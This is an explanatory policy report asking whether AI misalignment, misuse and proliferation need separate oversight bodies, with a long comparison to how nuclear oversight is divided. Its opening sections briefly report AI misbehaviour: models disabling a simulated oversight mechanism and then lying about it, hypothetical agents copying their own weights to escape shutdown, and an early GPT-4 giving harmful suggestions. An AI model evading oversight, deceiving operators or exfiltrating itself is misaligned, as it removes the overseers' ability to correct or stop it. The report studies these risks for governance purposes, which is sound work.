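# Whether misalignment and misuse of AI need separate oversight institutions

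## Three AI risks and what separate oversight would mean

AI oversight means that people outside AI companies check those companies and the systems they build. It mainly concerns general-purpose models, which can write, reason and program across many fields, and agents, which are these models with tools that let them run code or send messages with little human direction. An oversight institution is a body outside the developer that sets rules, gathers evidence, judges compliance or responds to breaches. It might be a regulator, a government testing laboratory or an international organization.

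Severe harm from AI can arise in three ways. A system can act against the intentions of the people who run it, people can use it to do harm, or dangerous models and the means of building them can spread to actors who would not otherwise have them. Governments that want to oversee AI have to decide whether one institution should handle all three risks or each needs its own.

### The three risks

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes a small example. Researchers trained an agent on game levels in which a coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its performance in training did not reveal the problem, because on those levels going to that spot always meant getting the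 coin.

Misalignment matters most because it is the main cause of *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an agent could copy its model weights to rented servers and keep working there after its operators switch off the original. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it.) Researchers have seen some elements of loss of control in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

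Misalignment is different from loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that strong enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control, though researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable one. They also describe a scale of control failures. A deviation does little harm and is easy to interrupt, a bounded loss of control does great harm but people can still interrupt it, and a strict loss of control does great harm and persists.

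Official definitions of loss of control cover different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report* includes only scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. An institution whose mandate used the EU's wording could take up any model that people can no longer reliably steer, whereas one with the narrower wording would mostly prepare for a catastrophe.

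*Misuse* means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker using a model to help attack a power grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, counts as misuse only what users do against the developer's wishes. That limit is natural for a company but too narrow for an overseer, since the developer may be the one who means harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "bad principal problem": the better a system obeys a malicious owner, the worse the result. A company's protections against misuse by its customers do not address this problem.

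*Proliferation* is the spread of dangerous models, or of the chips and knowledge needed to build them, to more actors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that governments have mostly tried to prevent it by restricting chips, for instance through export controls. Finished models spread more easily than chips. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an interface that the developer can restrict or shut down. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run and pass on, and that nobody can recall.

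The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how quickly hacking ability spreads to open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. The model trailed by nearly seven months on longer attacks against simulated networks. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

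A developer can also copy a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a developer can put questions to a rival's model in bulk and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude in such campaigns.

The three risks differ chiefly in who or what intends the harm. In misuse a person intends it, while in misalignment no person does and any unwanted aim lies in the system. Proliferation may involve no intent to harm at all. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights may want to help researchers, and a chip smuggler may only want money. The harm then depends on what later holders do with the model, or on what the model itself does once they have it. Proliferation is therefore better understood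 as a condition that makes the other two risks more likely and harder to contain than as a third kind of harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats it in much this way, listing rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as threats and nonproliferation as one of the remedies.

### Cases that fit more than one risk

Sorting risks by intent works in clear cases but fails in some of the most worrying ones. A criminal group might steal the weights of a model that its developer had monitored closely because the model sometimes evaded instructions. The group might then use the model for fraud without that monitoring and find that it cannot stop the model. The theft would be proliferation, the fraud would be misuse, and the outcome would be loss of control. The thieves could also be reckless rather than malicious, and Guest and colleagues want strong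 security around model weights partly to keep such people from stealing and deploying unsafe systems.

Misalignment can also come first. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it exfiltrate its own weights. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that people may also cause a loss of control on purpose, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI.

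Such events are boundary cases, which means they fall under more than one of the three risks or nobody knows their type when they come to light. Not knowing the type may be a bigger problem for institutions than the overlap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists what could go wrong with a single powerful model before its release: an outsider could steal the weights, the developers could misuse the model, or the model could copy itself out. An engineer who finds a copy of the weights on an unfamiliar server may not be able to tell whether it was stolen or escaped. If separate institutions handle theft and escape, somebody has to decide which one takes the case before anyone knows what happened.

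### What an oversight institution does

"Oversight" is a loose word for several jobs, and they come in a rough order.

1. **Setting rules.** The institution decides what developers must do and at what point the duty begins. A US executive order of 2023, for example, made companies notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
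2. **Gathering evidence.** It collects reports, inspects sites and runs tests, among them dangerous-capability evaluations, which show whether a model can do something that would be harmful if it were done in earnest.
3. **Judging.** It decides whether the evidence amounts to a breach or to an unacceptable risk.
4. **Responding.** It acts to limit the harm, for instance by halting a training run, cutting off an agent's access or warning other governments.
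5. **Enforcing.** It makes its decisions hold against someone who resists, through fines, the loss of a license or criminal charges.

An institution can do one of these jobs and neglect another. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that the 2023 order required companies to disclose the results of their safety tests but did not require them to run any particular test or report any particular capability. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

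Hastings-Woodhouse's own design covers most of the list. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The design is for an AI project that the US government would run itself, so we can learn little from it about enforcement against a private company or a foreign state.

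Responding to an incident and enforcing rules have different requirements. A response to a runaway agent has to come within hours and on incomplete evidence, while a penalty has to survive an appeal. An institution built for one may be bad at the other, whichever risk is involved.

### Degrees of separation

Oversight can be separated to different degrees. The most separate arrangement is a set of treaties, each with its own members, budget and staff, so that a state can join one and stay out of another. Next are separate agencies of the same government, followed by departments of one agency under a common head. The least separate arrangement is teams that are responsible for different risks but share inspectors and data.

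Hastings-Woodhouse's project is near that end. One team estimates the risks and other people manage them, so that nobody evaluates their own work. But reports of dangerous capabilities go to the risk monitors, the internal auditors and the leadership.

Legally separate institutions can also work together. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, answer to different governments, but they jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They found that its misuse protections did not block offensive hacking.

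So the answer may differ by task. Testing seems suited to sharing, at least in part, because Uuk and colleagues note that evaluations of persuasion and of autonomous replication (a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself) bear on both misuse and loss of control. This does not mean that the same people should judge the results or decide on penalties.

The need for separate institutions may also differ between the national and the international level. A national agency can rely on courts and police, and one statute can give it authority over several risks. An international body has only the powers its member states grant it, and states might let inspectors count their chips but refuse them access to their models. A country could reasonably have a single AI agency and still sign separate treaties on different risks.

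### Two opposing intuitions

The case for separate oversight starts with the different expertise that misalignment and misuse require. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver can recompute it to check for errors caused by noise. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can change the message and attach a new one. Detecting forgery takes a code that depends on a secret key, which comes from a different discipline. By the same reasoning, people who study why training produces unintended aims are not the right people to catch a terrorist using a false account. Shah and colleagues likewise hold that measures against bad human actors differ significantly from measures against bad AI actors.

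Their own lists of measures weaken the point somewhat, however, because monitoring and access control appear under both misuse and misalignment. Their second line of defense against misalignment also borrows from computer security by treating the model as an untrusted insider. The expertise needed for the two risks differs most during training and least once the model is running.

The opposing intuition is that each model should have a single overseer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, puts dangerous capabilities in a single category because the same capability can do mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues (2024) trace how an attack on a system can set off a chain of events that harms bystanders. Lin and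 colleagues, though interested in the boundary, also accept that attacks can have this effect, as when a hacker hijacks a self-driving car and causes a crash.

Another argument for a single overseer is that reducing one risk can raise another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that anyone who wants to seize power with an advanced AI needs one that reliably follows instructions. Better alignment therefore makes AI more useful to such people. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although other approaches need not.

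Whether aligning an AI system also protects against misuse depends largely on whom the system obeys. Guest and colleagues recall that OpenAI first trained its model GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. It did what its user wanted even though the request was harmful. A model that follows a well-meaning developer instead would refuse, so aligning it with that developer also protects against misuse.

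An agency responsible only for misalignment might approve a change in training that an agency responsible for misuse would oppose, and someone has to weigh the two risks against each other. A single institution could do this, but separate agencies might also manage it if they had a duty to consult each other or reported to a common superior.

People look to the nuclear field because it also combines civilian benefits with the potential for mass destruction, and because states have decades of experience assigning related nuclear tasks to different bodies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, a scarce physical input that governments can track. By September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general was also making the nuclear comparison, as Digital Journal reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The comparison is much weaker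 for published models, which "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

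## How nuclear oversight is divided

Nuclear oversight consists of five main tasks, and no single body performs them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each state has to guard that material and keep its own reactors safe, and the IAEA provides standards and advice for both. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) watches for nuclear explosions. The governments of supplier countries control exports of nuclear technology.

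### Safeguards

*IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden) defines safeguards as technical measures for verifying that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons. Their main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires every other member to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country.

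The state describes the design of each facility to the IAEA, keeps accounts of the nuclear material there and regularly reports what has come in, what has gone out and what remains. IAEA inspectors then compare the accounts with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA calls an unbroken chain of observation "continuity of knowledge", and it saves inspectors from measuring everything again.

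In 2025, IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspectors also judge how much missing material matters, using the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the threshold is 25 kg of it in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) or 75 kg in uranium of lower enrichment. Critics consider these values too high; the Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

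Each kind of material also has a deadline for detection. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, the goal is about a year.

#### An accounting example

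Suppose a plant extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It starts the year with 300 kg, takes in 5,000 kg and ships 4,900 kg, so 400 kg should remain according to its books. At the end of the year the staff stop the plant, measure everything and find 376 kg.

Material unaccounted for = (300 + 5,000 − 4,900) − 376 = 24 kg

The gap is three significant quantities of plutonium, but it may be the sum of small errors in weighing and chemical analysis. If the combined standard error is 1% of what passes through the plant, or 50 kg, a gap of 24 kg is well within the range of chance.

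If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years without a diversion, they can respond only to gaps above 82 kg (1.645 standard errors). A diversion must exceed that threshold by at least another 82 kg for them to have a 95% chance of catching it. The smallest diversion they can reliably detect is therefore about 165 kg, or 20 significant quantities.

An annual balance is not enough for a large plant of this kind, so the IAEA also takes more frequent measurements, uses cameras and keeps inspectors on site almost constantly. Accounting is far more reliable at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count.

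#### The search for undeclared activity

Accounts can reveal only the loss of material that the state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at a site where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared material. The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must report much more, including its uranium mines and any manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. The inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories examine for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with satellite images, trade records and scientific publications.

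How much the IAEA can conclude about a state depends on these powers. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, or about two-fifths of all states under safeguards, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material or activity existed. These figures come from the agency's annual findings, reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

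A country with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most reporting and inspection. The IAEA's Board tightened the standard text in 2005, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw conclusions about states that have kept the original version.

#### Who judges and who enforces

The IAEA's staff gather the evidence, and the director general reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors, which votes on whether a state has broken its agreement. If the Board finds a violation, the IAEA's statute requires it to report the violation to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild, such as withdrawing technical assistance or suspending membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind all states, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

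In practice the Board also chooses when to report a case to the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The IAEA Board's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution of 10 June 2026 adopted by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, deplores Iran's failure to remedy this over the following year. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council, but said it was ready to address the "timing and content" of a report. In an earlier round of the dispute, the Board referred Iran in February 2006, a little over four months after its September 2005 finding against the country.

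#### IAEA access in Iran

The IAEA currently cannot carry out most of its safeguards work in Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. By Iran's count, inspectors had made 11 inspections by early November, all at undamaged facilities. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board adopted a new resolution on Iran.

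Work stopped again when the United States and Israel launched further attacks on 28 February 2026. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA director general's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since February, inspectors are known to have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went there on 1–3 June and, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), again on 12–15 September. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place inspectors reached in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

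The most serious gap concerns highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the 2025 attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is the basis for the common statement, repeated in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, that Iran could make ten weapons from the stock if it enriched the uranium further. Inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and the agency could not say how much was left or where it was.

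Satellite images only partly fill the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. But it could not confirm the purpose of the traffic or the activity without visiting the sites, as WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports.

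The IAEA does not know the location of Iran's Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, even though Iran declared it. Iran announced the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen it. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to the confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

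The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 is meant to give the agency much earlier notice of new nuclear facilities. The rule requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build one, whereas the older rule let the state wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. The IAEA describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified rule.

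Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the US president threatens its nuclear sites. It also fears that others could exploit what inspectors learn, and it complained to the agency about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, the Associated Press reports. The agency answers that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's fear and its legal duty may both be real, but the dispute shows that, in practice, inspectors cannot enter a facility if the state refuses.

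### Physical protection

Safeguards check whether a state keeps its commitments. Under physical protection, the state itself guards nuclear material and sites against thieves and saboteurs.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, at first dealt mainly with international transport. Its parties must protect shipments, make the theft of nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. An amendment in force since 2016 also requires them to protect material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. It makes each state responsible for its entire protection system.

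A government normally uses intelligence about possible attackers to prepare a *design basis threat*, which describes the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers a site must withstand, including any help from employees. The operator then plans fences, alarms, vaults and guards to match, and the national regulator approves the plan and tests it. The plan's success depends largely on timing. If intruders need 12 minutes after the first alarm to reach a vault and open it, guards who arrive within 8 minutes can stop them. If the alarm goes off 5 minutes late, the intruders need only 7 more minutes, so guards who take 8 minutes arrive too late.

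The strictest category in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material begins at 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, a fifth of the significant quantity used in safeguards. A lower threshold makes sense for physical protection, since a thief could combine several small hauls.

Countries share little information about physical protection. Parties must tell the IAEA which laws they have passed to carry out the Convention, but they don't have to reveal how they guard particular sites, which is what an attacker would want to know. A government that wants an outside opinion can invite an International Physical Protection Advisory Service mission. The IAEA sends a team of foreign experts to visit sites and compare them with international guidance. The team gives the government a confidential report, and the government decides how to respond.

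Because of this secrecy, the IAEA cannot tell other countries whether a state guards its material well, even though a theft there would endanger them too. The Convention applies mainly to material in peaceful use, while most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military hands. Wealth and experience do not guarantee good protection. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them aged 82, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium.

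### Nuclear safety

Preventing accidents is also mainly a national task. A company that wants to run a reactor submits an analysis of how the plant would respond to equipment failures, earthquakes and other hazards. The national regulator checks the analysis, issues a license with conditions and sends inspectors. It can order the plant to shut down, which no international body can do.

The IAEA's safety standards bind only the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, though many governments choose to write them into national law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, binds its parties but contains no penalties. Every three years, each party reports on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants. Other governments send written questions, and delegates discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. IAEA teams also review regulators and individual plants on request.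 The whole arrangement relies on peer pressure among governments.

Such pressure can fail. An IAEA mission advised Japan in 2007 to clarify the roles of its two national safety bodies, and Japan still had both when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention so that operators would also have to upgrade existing plants where reasonably achievable. The parties could not agree on this in 2015 and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

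International law is stricter about warning other countries after an accident. In 1986 the outside world first learned of the Chernobyl disaster from radiation alarms at a Swedish power plant. Within months, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify the IAEA and affected countries of any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The IAEA passes on the information and can arrange assistance.

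### Test-ban monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, so a preparatory commission, also known as the CTBTO, builds and runs the monitoring system.

The full system will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and about nine-tenths are complete. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, and hydroacoustic stations monitor the oceans for explosions. Infrasound stations detect sound waves in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations test the air for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases such as xenon.

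The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there combine the signals, estimate where and when each event happened, and produce a first list within a few hours. Analysts then correct the list and remove false events. Member states receive the raw data and the reviewed bulletins.

Seismic waves can show whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, but usually only radioactive traces can prove that an explosion was nuclear. An underground test may release such traces weeks later or never. The Data Centre therefore reports its measurements, and the treaty leaves governments to judge whether a state has tested a weapon. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017, though it could miss a very small explosion.

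Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test will be able to request an on-site inspection. The procedure is fast for an international organization:

1. The requesting state submits its evidence, which may come from the CTBTO's network or from its own satellites and sensors.
2. The Executive Council, in which 51 states will sit, decides within 96 hours. At least 30 members must vote in favor.
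3. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs such as aftershocks, disturbed ground and escaping gas.
4. The Council reviews their findings. A conference of all the parties can recommend collective measures, and the case can go to the United Nations.

Because the threshold is 30 members and not a majority of the votes cast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Twenty-two states could block an inspection simply by abstaining. IAEA safeguards inspectors, by contrast, do not need a Board vote for each routine visit.

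This inspection procedure is not available yet because the treaty is not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty can enter into force only after all 44 of a particular group of states, which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

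The politics have become more difficult. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing in late 2025. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. An on-site inspection could help settle such an accusation, but nobody can request one. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding difficulties also threaten the monitoring.

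### Export controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. The group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It keeps one list of equipment and material designed for nuclear use and another of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, that also have ordinary industrial uses.

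An exporter applies to its own government for a license. Officials look at the buyer, the stated purpose and the risk that the goods will end up in a weapons program. For items on the nuclear list, the guidelines normally require the buyer's country to have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. If they refuse a license, their government tells the rest of the group, so that no other supplier takes the order without knowing of the refusal.

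Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes its own export licensing decisions, and the group has no inspectors to check them. Members decide by consensus on changes to the guidelines and on new members, which gives every government a veto. China has long used its veto to keep India out. Members can also agree to loosen the rules when a powerful member wants an exception. In 2008, after strong US pressure, the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, although India has never joined the NPT.

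Suppliers outside the group are another weakness. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan built a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member, and shipped them through Dubai. In 2004, after the network was exposed, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of goods that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Many poorer countries still have few officials who can recognize such goods.

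### Law, money and staff

The five tasks differ greatly in legal force and resources. The amounts and staff numbers in the table are rounded and are for the mid-2020s.

| Task | Legal force | Membership | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Binding agreements with the IAEA; the Additional Protocol is voluntary but binds states that join | 191 states with agreements in force | About €160 million from the IAEA's regular budget | About 900, including some 300 inspectors |
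| Physical protection | Binding Convention and Amendment; IAEA guidance is voluntary | More than 160 parties to the Convention and more than 130 to the Amendment | Mostly national; IAEA assistance depends largely on donations | National guards and regulators; no international inspectorate |
| Safety | Binding Convention without penalties; IAEA standards are mostly voluntary | More than 90 parties | Mostly national; about €40 million from the IAEA's regular budget for safety and security together | National regulators; IAEA staff and visiting experts |
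| Test-ban monitoring | Treaty not in force | 179 ratifications | About $130 million | About 300 |
| Export controls | Suppliers' guidelines are voluntary; Resolution 1540 binds all states | 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group | No common budget | National licensing officers; no common staff |

The IAEA as a whole has a regular budget of a little over €400 million and about 2,500 staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear safety and security in one country, spends more than $900 million a year and employs roughly 2,800 people. In 2024 the IAEA carried out safeguards checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and its safeguards budget comes to around €120,000 for each.

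A treaty's legal force is a poor guide to what its overseers can do. Iran is fully bound by its safeguards agreement, but inspectors still cannot reach its enriched uranium. The test-ban treaty is not in force, yet its monitoring network operates because the states that host the stations want it to. Sensors outside a country can also record an explosion without that country's permission, while inspectors have to be on site to weigh uranium.

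National and international bodies also divide the work of oversight differently. A national safety regulator can set detailed rules, inspect a plant, judge the results and shut the plant down. In international safeguards, IAEA staff collect the evidence, the Board judges it and the Security Council decides on sanctions. Governments have not given the expert inspectors the power to punish a state, so a political decision can come long after a clear technical finding.

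## Why nuclear tasks were split, and what happened when some were merged

Governments built the nuclear division of labor piece by piece, adding each part after a particular event or political opening and mostly leaving the older parts alone. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and 81 nations approved its statute in 1956. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after France and China had acquired nuclear weapons and it had become clear that the IAEA's early checks, which covered individual plants or fuel deliveries, would not stop other countries from doing the same. India's 1974 nuclear test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the end of the Cold War made a complete test ban possible.

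Fischer observes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance while things went well and gave it a larger role after a failure. Its safety work grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and its inspections became stronger after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991. The present division of nuclear tasks therefore reflects what governments would accept at particular moments, which may differ from what works best.

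### The IAEA's bid to run the test ban

The test ban is the most revealing case because governments already had a plausible body in Vienna, the IAEA, and still decided to create another one there. Negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that then had 38 member states. Sweden had proposed a treaty text under which the IAEA would verify the ban, and the conference invited the agency to explain what it could do. Mohamed ElBaradei, later its director general, presented a paper in February.

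The IAEA already monitored radioactivity in the air, ran a 24-hour system for reporting nuclear emergencies and could analyze samples in its laboratories. Its inspections had ranged from routine visits by a single inspector to a team of 30 in Iraq, and it had a building and a working administration. Finland told the Conference on Disarmament that the IAEA would be the best choice on grounds of technical competence and cost.

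Patricia Lewis, who directed a British research group on treaty verification, compared this bid with the alternatives in a chapter of *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Arnett, 1994). She used three criteria. Every party should have a say in decisions and receive data it could understand, even if it had few experts. Decisions should be quick, because inspectors need to record the aftershocks of a suspected explosion within about two weeks and ideally within hours. The arrangement should also be cheap and simple enough not to delay the treaty.

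Four main designs were on the table, and they differed most in who could start an inspection.

| Design | Proposal | How an inspection would start | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| States exchange data through national bodies | Sweden, 1983 | A state asks, and the suspected state may refuse | Up to a month's delay even after consent; unequal access to satellite images |
| The IAEA runs the system | Sweden, 1993 | The IAEA inspects if further data from the parties do not settle a question | Little experience with seismic data; a governing board chosen for other purposes |
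| A small new body buys some services from the IAEA | Australia, 1994 | A state asks, and the inspection proceeds unless the director general or three-quarters of a council finds the request frivolous or abusive | A state with few allies could rarely block an inspection |
| An autonomous authority | Draft amendment to the 1963 partial test ban, 1991 | The authority can act on its own data | Probably expensive; states may not trust officials with the decision |

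Some objections to the IAEA were technical. It had never interpreted seismic data on the scale a test ban would require, and the Swedish plan might have produced 100 pages of it a day. The agency also had little spare office space. If the new work needed a larger building, the IAEA could face the same lease negotiations that had slowed the start of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was then being set up in The Hague.

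Other objections concerned who would be in charge. The IAEA's Board has 35 seats, some of which might belong to states outside the test ban, while most parties to the ban would have no seat. The same dispute arose over the new organization's council, where one proposal would have drawn members from the states on the IAEA Board. According to Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report by a group that followed the talks, critics replied that this would put "the foxes in charge of the henhouse" by favoring countries with large nuclear industries.

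India sat on the IAEA Board at the time but preferred "a separate specific organization", as its ambassador said in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1994). He gave no reason in that speech, although he insisted that verification treat all states alike and attacked the Nuclear Suppliers Group as discriminatory.

By July 1994, Lewis reported, the IAEA's bid had already lost much of its support, and Australia's idea of using the agency as a subcontractor was gaining. In October 1995 Acronym counted only Brazil and Egypt on Sweden's side. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that in spring 1996 the chairman of the talks listed six unresolved issues, which included the distribution of council seats but not the choice between the IAEA and a new body.

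Johnson (2009), a campaigner who reported on the negotiations from Geneva, confirms in her history *Unfinished Business* that Sweden was the bid's chief supporter and that delegates came to agree on an independent organization. She does not explain why they rejected the IAEA. The discovery that Iraq had deceived IAEA inspectors may have hurt the agency's chances, but neither she nor Lewis gives it as a reason.

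Delegates did want the CTBTO to be near the IAEA. Geneva also offered to host it, but Vienna made it easier to share expertise and services with the IAEA, which the treaty allows as a way to save money. Austria had long provided the UN buildings in Vienna for one schilling a year, so a second organization there did not need to pay much for premises.

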